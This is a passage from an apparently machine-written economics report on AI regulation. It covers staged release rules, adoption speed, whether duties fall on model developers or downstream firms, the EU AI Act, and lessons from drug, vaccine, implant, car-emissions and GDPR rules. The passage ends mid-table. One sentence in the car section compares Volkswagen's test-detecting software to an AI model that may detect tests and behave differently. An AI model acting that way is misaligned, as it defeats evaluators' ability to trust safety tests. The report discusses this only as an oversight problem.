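where *u* is the value of the system to one user, *N* is the number of people, and *h* is the harm that society expects one user to impose on each person. The term *χ* is the developer's own exposure, which is 1 if it suffers like any other person and 0 if it does not suffer at all. The developer instead compares *u* with *χ* times its own, lower estimate of *h*.

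Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user, but each person's use of it harms a million people by a tenth of a cent each. The total harm is $1,000 per user, so society should not want a full release. But the developer counts at most a tenth of a cent of that harm, so it releases the product.

Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the government collects the tax after the harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. For example, a regulator might see a 10% chance that a model will cause $50 billion of damage, while the developer sees a 1% chance. The regulator would then expect a bill of $5 billion, and the developer $500 million. If the model would bring in $3 billion, the developer would release it, even though the regulator expects the damage to exceed the benefit.

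A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, can stop a harmful full release, but it works less well for controlling the size of the trial. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release afterwards, so it wants a larger trial than is best for society. To correct this, the regulator would have to set the tax according to how optimistic the developer is. But developers can keep their beliefs private, and they would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate cannot lead every developer to choose the right size of trial.

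Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. First, the regulator either permits full release or limits the number of people in a trial. Then it uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because even the most optimistic developer can sell only up to the limit. In the model, this rule achieves the best outcome for society, but an ordinary tax per user does not.

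"Best" here means best according to society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. The paper assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society, and does not consider a regulator that exaggerates the danger. Such a regulator would use the same powers to block useful products. The two-stage rule also depends on being able to withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, the regulator in the model allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest.

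Developers sometimes run limited releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This fits their prediction that a developer will choose a trial when it sees enough risk to itself. But the example does not show that the trial was as small, or the later decision as cautious, as society would want.

### Why approval may not stop developers aiming too high

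The 2026 paper starts with a finished system, so it cannot show how approval affects what developers build. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023, revised 2024) address this in an earlier version, a working paper with the same title. In their model, the developer first chooses how far to go beyond existing technology. A more ambitious system is more useful, but its harm is more uncertain.

Research has found that, under certain conditions, a developer facing well-run testing and approval still builds something riskier than society would choose. Suppose two designs cost the same to develop. The cautious one would bring $6 billion in benefits and $1 billion in external harm, while the ambitious one would bring $8 billion in benefits and $5 billion in external harm. Society would gain $5 billion from the cautious design and $3 billion from the ambitious one. A regulator that approves anything with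 a net benefit would accept either. The developer collects the benefits and bears almost none of the harm, so it builds the ambitious design.

The regulator could threaten to approve only the cautious design. But once the developer has built the ambitious one, refusing it would cost society $3 billion in net benefits, so the developer can predict that the regulator will give in. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the regulator has a reason to abandon it later.

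A serious limitation of approval rules is that they give a developer a reason to reach the standard but not to exceed it, so the standard has to be high enough. A legislature could make the threat to refuse approval more credible by writing a fixed standard into law. A regulator that expects to deal with the same companies for years also has a reason to refuse one beneficial model in order to influence the next.

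Testing before release can justify more ambitious development. In one numerical example in the earlier version, a planner acting for society would choose an innovation level of 0.16 if it had to release the system to everyone at once, but 10.7 if it could run a trial first. An unregulated developer would choose 0.6. The planner can take the greater risk because the trial fully reveals the harm and it can withdraw a bad system. Real trials are much less reliable, so the example shows what is possible under favourable assumptions.

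### The case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and the more capable it is by then, the more damage it does. Some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

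A sector should switch to the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do and how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology. As time passes without a disaster, people have reason to think one is less likely, so more sectors should switch.

In the paper's illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back, and the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. By the paper's formula, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

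When the potential damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth means more damage if things go wrong. It also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth makes quicker adoption worthwhile.

The exact number of years is not a reliable estimate, because Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs for illustration and nobody knows the true values. Their more robust finding is that companies switch too early when they bear only part of the damage. They also examine a remedy that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely but keeps it out of high-risk sectors until a set date. This resembles the EU's stricter duties for high-risk uses.

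In this model the technology improves at the same rate under any rules, so the paper does not show how slower adoption would affect research. The basic condition suggests that how a waiting period ends matters a lot. If a ban on medical use expires after five years regardless of what developers do, safety work does not bring sales forward, and the ban mainly makes medical AI a worse investment. If the ban ends when a developer provides good evidence of safety, the developer can start selling sooner by doing safety work.

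### Do early rules prevent useful experiments?

Early rules could stop people from discovering what a technology is good for and how it goes wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". They also summarise a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn about a technology's harms by using it, so it can be right to adopt the technology faster if its adoption can be reversed.

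This challenges Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They defend it as a simplification, since people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that society might learn more from early use, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Cost is another part of the objection. Testing that costs $50 million hardly affects a model that would bring in $10 billion, but it ends a project that would bring in $40 million. People may try their most unusual ideas, including ideas for safer systems, in small projects. A rule that applies only above a certain level of capability or risk avoids much of this problem.

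The main reply is that a limited trial lets people learn while exposing fewer of them to harm. This is convincing for common problems. If one user in 100 receives dangerous medical advice, a trial with a few thousand users will reveal it, and releasing the product to 100 million people would harm many more users while revealing little more.

The objection is stronger for rare problems. If a model causes serious harm to one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of producing at least one case, compared with about 95% for a trial with 300,000 users. A regulator that insists on small trials may therefore approve a dangerous model because no harm appeared in the trial, and discover the harm only after full release.

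Larger trials are a reasonable answer when the harm falls on one user at a time and the developer can withdraw the model, but a poor one when a single user could help cause an epidemic or when people can download the model and keep it. In those cases, real use could reveal the danger too late, so the regulator has to rely more on tests done before anyone outside the company has access.

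## Should the rule bind the model's developer or the companies that build on it?

So far, the developer has been the one that must pass the test. But a hospital or a bank often buys its AI from a company that has built a product on someone else's model. A government can put duties on the developer, which is upstream in this supply chain, on the downstream companies that build on its model, or on both.

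### Rules on uses and rules on models

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have argued that the law should govern uses of AI, not the models themselves. The same model can check a student's grammar and help a clinic screen patients. A mistake matters far more in the clinic, so on this view the law should regulate the clinic's software but not the grammar checker.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, relied partly on this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether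 a system was being used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones. That is a reason to cover more models, or to select them by something other than size and cost, rather than to leave them unregulated. California Compute's advocacy page *sb 1047 veto* replies that the state should have passed the bill and widened it later.

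The same page quotes an open letter to Newsom from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from current and former employees of AI companies. They considered it feasible for frontier developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Putting this duty on the developer makes sense for practical reasons. The developer can change what a model learns in training, which a company that rents access to the finished model cannot do. It can also fix a fault once for everyone. If the developer could remove a fault for $1 billion, and 30 downstream companies would otherwise spend $50 million each guarding against it, or $1.5 billion in total, having the developer fix it would save $500 million.

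Some uses involve no downstream company. The hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 were using Anthropic's own product, so a duty on companies that build on Claude would not have affected them.

A rule on uses also puts less of the developer's income at stake. Suppose only medical and financial products have to pass the test, and they account for $2 billion of the $10 billion in the running example. The $1 billion of safety work then costs the developer more than it gains, so the developer doesn't do it. The downstream companies might do it instead, but only if they have the skills and enough access to the model.

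### How a weak rule could make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how a duty on either a model's developer or a company that builds on the model changes what the other does. They acknowledge that rules on developers alone could let companies that sell risky products avoid responsibility. In an earlier version of the paper, they warn that rules on downstream companies alone could burden small firms and miss the largest ones.

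Their simplest case has one developer and one downstream company. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, *d*. The downstream company can then raise it to a final level, *s*. Safer products earn more, so customers in this example do pay for safety. The two companies share the revenue equally, and each pays for its own safety work. With the cost and revenue parameters all set to 1,

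developer's profit = ½ × *s* − *d*²,

downstream company's profit = ½ × *s* − (*s* − *d*)².

The cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done, so doubling the work quadruples the cost. An extra unit of safety brings each company half a unit of revenue. Each company therefore invests until its marginal cost reaches half a unit, which happens at 0.25. The developer invests 0.25, the downstream company adds 0.25, and final safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

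Now a regulator requires the downstream company to bring safety to at least 0.49. The product already meets this requirement at 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the downstream company would still add only 0.25, so final safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer's profit to 0.125. With the rule, the downstream company has to raise safety to 0.49 by itself. The developer then collects 0.245 in revenue and spends nothing, so it prefers to do no safety work.

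The downstream company barely stays in business, earning 0.245 and spending 0.2401 for a profit of 0.0049. The rule was meant to protect safety, but it has lowered final safety from 0.5 to 0.49, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

A fall of 0.01 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. By the same arithmetic, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing, and the product ends up at the required level. A requirement of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by not investing, so the rule has no effect.

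The table compares this with stronger rules and with rules on the developer. Laufer and colleagues work through the case where both companies have duties. The rows for a downstream level of 1 alone and an upstream level of 0.5 alone come from applying their formulas to the same example.

| Required safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
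|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 downstream | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 downstream | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 upstream | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule on the downstream company does raise safety. The developer then invests just enough to keep that company from giving up, and takes all the profit. In this example the developer earns more under either downstream rule than under no rule, which gives developers a commercial reason to favour rules on uses. This does not show that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 for that reason, since a company can also sincerely believe a bill would harm innovation.

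When the regulator binds both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. A voluntary agreement to do the same work would fail because the downstream company moves last. Suppose the developer invests 0.5 because the downstream company has promised to add another 0.5. Once the developer has invested, the downstream company does better by adding only 0.25, which raises its profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 and leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it does not invest 0.5. A rule that binds both makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

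These figures assume that the companies split revenue equally whatever the rule. In the appendix to the earlier version, Laufer and colleagues instead let them renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule and before either invests. The companies choose the split that maximizes their total profit. With a required level of 0.49 downstream, the developer takes 87.75% of the revenue and keeps investing almost as much as before (0.245) instead of stopping. Final safety still falls to 0.49, and the downstream company's profit falls to zero.

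Laufer and colleagues also analyze companies that invest in both capability and safety. They simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue splits and found that some rules backfired under each of three common theories of how companies bargain. They prove that, with these squared costs, if both companies would have invested in both capability and safety without a rule, some weak downstream rule will backfire. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their analysis.

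A weak rule can displace voluntary safety work only if companies would have done some without the rule. Backfiring is therefore a danger mainly for the kinds of safety that customers already buy, such as reliability, and much less for external harms that no customer pays to prevent.

### A theory in which weak rules do no harm

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. In this theory, one developer supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but occasionally does something harmful, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine, but the developer bears none of these losses directly.

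The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. An agency's own training data may suit its needs better than the developer's, but the developer's safety training helps every agency.

An agency adds training until another unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Suppose it reaches that point at 100 units of protection. If the developer supplies 40 units, the agency adds 60, and if the developer supplies only 10, it adds 90. A downstream rule requiring the agency to reach a total of 90 units changes nothing, because it already reaches 100. If the rule requires 120 and the developer supplies 40, the agency adds 80. Tsoy proves that a downstream rule never leads the developer to supply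 less protection than before.

The same logic limits what a rule on the developer can achieve. If the developer has to supply 70 units, the agencies add 30 and the total is still 100. The rule makes the chatbots safer only if it requires more than 100. A weaker rule can still save money because the developer does once what each agency would otherwise repeat.

Tsoy finds that the developer may do too little safety work even by the industry's own standards. Suppose some training would cost the developer $30 million and save each of ten agencies $5 million. The industry would gain $20 million. But if bargaining gives the developer only half of each agency's saving, it receives $25 million in higher fees and loses $5 million by doing the work. The agencies would be better off paying it more, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has made its decision. With 20 agencies, the developer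 would receive $50 million and do the work, so developers have more reason to invest in safety when their models are widely used.

In Tsoy's theory, a developer that charges per token invests no more in safety than one that charges a flat subscription, and sometimes less. Charging by use makes each use more expensive for the agencies, which reduces what the developer can gain from a safer model. Anthropic earns most of its money from charges based on use, so it falls into the less favourable case.

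Competition among the agencies generally has the opposite effect. A safer chatbot helps an agency win customers from its rivals, so the agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. But competition also lowers profits, which can give the agencies less reason to invest. Very strict rules carry a similar risk, because agencies may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. A subsidy for safety work would avoid that problem at the taxpayer's expense.

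### Which assumptions make the difference

Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its predictions on real companies. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The point about bargaining is only partly convincing, since Laufer and colleagues do let companies bargain over revenue and still find that rules can backfire. Competition also seems less important than it first appears, because in Tsoy's simplified equations each agency chooses its safety spending without regard to how much its rivals spend.

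A larger difference is how the downstream company responds when the developer does less. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, without a rule, the downstream company adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts its safety work gets a less safe product and loses revenue. A weak rule prevents that loss by forcing the downstream company to fill the gap. In Tsoy's theory, the downstream company fills the gap even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to save money.

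The papers also differ in who pays for the extra work. In the example with a required level of 0.49, the developer saves 0.0625 by investing nothing, while the downstream company's costs rise by about 0.178. The developer ignores that increase because it receives a fixed share of revenue. In Tsoy's theory, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work, and a customer facing a large safety bill will pay less for the model. If half of the increase came back to the developer as a lower fee, the developer would lose about 0.089, which is more than it saved, so it would have no reason to cut its safety work.

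Which theory fits better probably depends on the customer. A large bank can test a model, add its own safeguards and negotiate a lower price if the model needs a lot of work. A start-up may have to pay the published price, and may not discover how much work the model needs until after building a product. The rule seems more likely to backfire when downstream companies are small and cannot easily change developers.

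Both theories assume that a downstream company can only add to a model's safety, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that further training to improve performance can weaken a model's safeguards. Both theories also assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rule.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers ordinary errors, such as offensive language or unqualified advice, which more training data steadily reduces. A travel agency can teach its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it has little chance of finding out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no commercial reason to try. So Tsoy's finding that downstream companies will make up for a careless developer should not reassure anyone about catastrophic risks.

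### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies all along the AI supply chain. For example, if an employer sorts job applications with recruitment software that another company built on a general-purpose model, the model's developer, the software company and the employer all have duties.

Article 53 of the Act requires the model's developer to document how it built and tested the model. The developer must also give the recruitment company enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

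The recruitment company is responsible for the finished product. When the high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027, it will have to manage the product's risks, check the quality of any data it uses for training, and design the software so that people can oversee it. It will also have to show that the product meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The employer will have to follow the recruitment company's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the software, and watch for problems.

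A company can take on heavier duties by modifying the AI it buys. Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts a general system for a high-risk use, becomes responsible for it as if it had built it. The European Commission's guidelines also treat a downstream company as the developer of a new model if it modifies the original using more than about a third of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Most companies that adapt a frontier model will use far less, so the guidelines will not treat them as developers of a new model.

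This division looks like the arrangement that works best in Laufer and colleagues' example, where both the developer and the downstream company have duties. But here the two sets of duties largely concern different harms. The developer's systemic-risk duties address dangers such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. It makes sense to assign these to the developer, since a recruitment company could do little about either. The recruitment company's duties address problems such as unfair rejections.

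For unfair rejections, the Act therefore comes closer to binding only the downstream company. The developer has to provide information, but its model does not have to meet any particular standard of fairness in hiring. If the standard for recruitment software turns out weaker than what the market already achieves, Laufer and colleagues' theory suggests that developers might do less about bias and leave the work to their customers. Tsoy's theory suggests that they would not, because recruitment companies would pay less for a model that needed more correction.

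Researchers could start to check these predictions by giving successive general-purpose models the same hiring tasks before and after December 2027. If the models became less fair while the finished recruitment products only just met the standard, that would be evidence of backfiring. Developers may adjust earlier, so the first measurements would need to come well before the duties apply.

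## What did comparable rules do to investment in drugs, vaccines, implants, cars and apps?

Most AI rules are too recent for a before-and-after comparison, but economists have made such comparisons in older industries. It is hard to work out what would have happened without the rule. If a country tightens its drug law and companies then launch fewer drugs, the law may be responsible, or chemists may have run out of easy discoveries. The better studies therefore compare the companies a rule affected with similar ones it did not.

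### Drugs: proof that a product works

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe. If the FDA didn't object within a limited time, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted to stop companies from selling expensive drugs that did little good, but his proposals might not have passed without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

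In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) counted the drugs launched each year that contained a chemical never sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have been launched under the old law, he used data from before the change to fit an equation that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

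Fewer drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman checked what experts thought of the drugs from each period. In its reviews, the American Medical Association doubted the value of 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70, which suggests that the law improved the mix. However, the list of drugs that California would pay for under its public assistance programme included 43% of the older drugs and only 29% of the newer ones, which suggests the opposite.

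Peltzman concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the FDA's reviews. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. If he was right, the law came close to the earlier case in which good and bad products pass a test equally often. The estimate excludes unusually harmful drugs such as thalidomide, though he reported that separate work on them made the law look worse.

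Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) disputed the cause in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointing out that Peltzman's equation left out other possible reasons for the fall. Scientists might have used up the easy discoveries. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law said, and advances in safety science might have made testing more expensive.

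Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison because it introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than the American law was probably making drugs harder to develop in both countries. They estimated that the law roughly doubled the average cost of a new drug and accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost. Their estimate may be too low, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market.

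The FDA argued at first that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. No agreed list of important drugs existed, but sales figures make the claim doubtful. Drugs launched in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those launched in 1967–71. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, since a drug that saves lives may earn little if the disease is rare.

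Drug companies' research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell. The amendments evidently did not drive money out of drug research overall, and some of the extra spending paid for the tests that Congress wanted. AI developers might likewise release fewer models under a strict rule while spending more on each.

The law also seems to have changed which drugs companies developed. Peltzman found that important new drugs after 1962 appeared in categories almost twice as large, on average, as before. A company can recover the cost of approval more easily from a drug that many people take. Expensive tests for AI would probably also favour general-purpose models over specialised ones with few customers.

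Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. A 27-month review would outlast the 20-month lead of the hypothetical model in the earlier example.

### Vaccines: research follows expected sales

A release rule discourages investment by threatening a company's sales. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that instead made vaccines more profitable. In 1991 the government recommended that all infants receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 it decided that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would cover flu vaccination. A fund created in 1986 compensated people injured by certain childhood vaccines and protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

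These policies were meant to get more people vaccinated, not to encourage research, so a later rise in research is unlikely to have caused them. Finkelstein counted new clinical trials, which test vaccines on people, from 1983 to 1999. She compared six diseases or disease groups that the policies affected with up to 26 diseases that they did not.

Before the policies, companies started about one trial every two years for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. After seven years, the number of newly approved vaccines rose too. From the hepatitis B and flu policies, she estimated that each extra $1 of expected annual revenue led companies to spend 6 cents more a year on research.

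The number of trials rose within about a year, far too quickly for companies to have invented new vaccines in response. Manufacturers told Finkelstein that they often shelved vaccines that had passed early tests but did not look profitable. The policies apparently made some of those shelved vaccines worth testing on people.

She found no clear increase in patents or in the animal tests that come before clinical trials, even after allowing for lags of up to ten years. Her data on this early work were weaker, so she could have missed a small effect. Companies may also have doubted that the policies would last long enough to reward research many years from producing a vaccine.

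A release rule for AI might likewise lead developers to use safety methods they already have, such as filters and longer tests, before it leads them to fund basic research on safer designs. The problem may be less severe for AI, because a new model reaches the market much faster than a vaccine, which takes seven or eight years even counting only from the start of clinical trials.

More research was not always useful. The existing hepatitis B vaccines protected about 95% of people, so Finkelstein judged that companies were mainly trying to take each other's customers, at a cost of about $20 million a year. The blog Healthcare Economist objects that this view overlooks the value of choice and competition, since some people may prefer an oral vaccine to an injection.

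Flu vaccines had much more room to improve. In 1993 the best one protected only 58% of people, and a nasal vaccine approved ten years later protected 85% of healthy adults. Finkelstein's results suggest that the Medicare policy led to the new vaccine, but this extrapolates from her data. If it is right, the policy was meant to get more people vaccinated but produced a larger benefit by improving the vaccines. Governments can use the same incentive deliberately by promising to buy a product before it exists.

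### Implants: the supplier that stopped selling

Medical implants contain polymers (plastics and similar materials) that implant makers buy from chemical companies. In the early 1990s, the risk that patients would sue these suppliers over failed implants rose sharply. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared innovation in affected and unaffected technologies before and after this rise. They found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant effect on polymer patents.

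This probably happened because implant makers were small customers. Suppose a chemical company earns $100,000 a year from selling plastic to them, and those sales carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of lawsuits that would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss from lawsuits is $1 million a year, so it stops selling to implant makers and keeps selling the same plastic to everyone else. It has little reason to develop a safer plastic for such a small market, and the implant makers have to find another material.

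In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials from most of these lawsuits. The vaccine fund gives some reason to think that such protection can revive research. After it began, clinical trials rose for two of the four groups of vaccines it covered but did not clearly change for the other two. This is only indirect evidence about implants, because the fund also compensated injured patients and protected the makers of the finished product.

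*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by Galasso and Luo, examined lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, both the company that patients had sued and its rivals introduced fewer new products in the same category, but not in other categories, and their patenting did not slow down. Lawsuits may therefore keep products off the market without stopping the research behind them. A fall in new products is not necessarily bad when the lawsuits concern defective ones, and counts of products or patents do not measure how many injuries patients avoided.

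An AI developer could respond to a heavy legal duty as the chemical companies did. If hospitals bring in only a small part of its revenue but most of its legal risk, it can forbid medical use in its terms of service instead of making the model safer for patients. The companies that build medical products would then suffer most from a rule aimed at their supplier. But a frontier developer can do more than a polymer maker to fix the underlying problem, because it can retrain the model or change how it responds to medical questions.

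### Cars: a standard nobody could yet meet

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new American cars by about 90% by the mid-1970s. They could not legally sell cars that missed the target, and nobody had a device that could meet it and was ready for mass production. Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation, uses the law as an example of "technology-forcing" regulation, which sets a target to make an industry develop the means of reaching it.

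Carmakers said they could not meet the clean-air rules proposed in 1970. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an advocacy group's collection of industry warnings, quotes Ford executive Lee Iacocca as saying that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". An industry association told the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down.

Carmakers fitted most American cars of the 1975 model year with a catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead in petrol ruins converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also required unleaded petrol in cars that had one, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts.

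According to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026), cars on the road today are 99% cleaner than in 1970. Much of that improvement came from later and stricter rules. The article gives California much of the credit for the catalytic converter, because the state used its power to set tighter limits than the federal government. The federal law covered every new car in the country, so there were no exempt American carmakers to compare against to see how much the law achieved by itself.

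The carmakers did get more time. The Act let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year if the industry could not meet them, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings the agency held on this between 1972 and 1975. The EPA set weaker interim limits in 1973, and Congress postponed the full limits in 1974 and again in 1977. The original carbon monoxide limit did not apply to new cars until 1981. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxides limit in 1977 and restored it in 1990, starting with the 1994 model year.

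This is the commitment problem that Guerreiro and colleagues identified in AI approval. If the whole industry misses a deadline, the government has to either extend it or halt nearly all car sales, and carmakers know which it will prefer. They also know better than the government what their engineers could achieve with more effort.

A developer that expects an extension may have no incentive to do the safety work. In the running example, $1 billion of safety work raises a model's chance of passing from 50% to 80%, which is worth $3 billion to the developer. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the regulator will let the developer release a model that fails. The chance of release is then 87.5% without the work and 95% with it. The work is now worth $750 million, less than it costs, so the developer does not do it.

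The limits on car pollution still had a large effect, probably in part because compliance was easy to measure. A laboratory can run a car through a standard test and weigh the pollutants in its exhaust, so engineers knew exactly what they had to achieve. But in 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official test and fully controlled pollution only during it. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for an AI model that may detect tests would be to monitor its behaviour with real customers.

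### Apps: fines after the sale

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. A company does not need approval before launching an app, but it can face fines of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue if it breaks the rules.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world. They used two commercial databases of deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European companies made fewer deals and raised less money. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that relied on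 data and those that sold to consumers.

The size of the fall is uncertain. ITIF (2018), a think tank critical of the GDPR, cited an early version of the paper as finding 18% fewer deals. In a later press release, DCI, which funded some of the research, reported 26.1% fewer deals each month and 33.8% less money per deal. Together, these figures would mean that European companies raised about half as much as they otherwise would have. DCI said the long-run effect was unclear.

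A comparison between regions can also exaggerate the damage if investors move money from one to the other. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move five from Europe to America. Europe has lost 5% of its deals, but it now has about 10% fewer than America. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that established American investors became less likely to fund European deals alone or to lead them, a role that usually includes much of the work of assessing the company.

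Investors had two years' notice of the GDPR, but Jia and colleagues found much smaller effects on investment in that period than after the law began to apply. Investors may have paid little attention until companies had to bear the costs, or they may have been unable to tell what the law would require in practice. Either way, the finding suggests that developers may not change their training plans as soon as a government passes an AI law.

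*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a mathematical model of the app market, it estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

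Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and left out an important variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps left the Play Store because of the GDPR. They thought other changes in the store might explain the departures better. The fall in new apps is more relevant to investment than the departure of old ones, many of which may have had few users. But without a control group, it is also hard to tell how much of that fall the GDPR caused.

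The law did change what companies built. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, NBER's summary of the same study, notes that apps became less intrusive. A developer who designs an app to collect less data has redirected investment as the EU intended, but the study suggests that many others built nothing.

### Why the results differed

The table compares the five cases on three features that could explain how companies responded.

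| Case | Did profit depend on approval? | Was compliance measurable? | Could companies sell elsewhere? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Partly, through trials that FDA staff had to interpret | Yes, in countries with looser rules | New drugs fell by 61%, while research spending rose |
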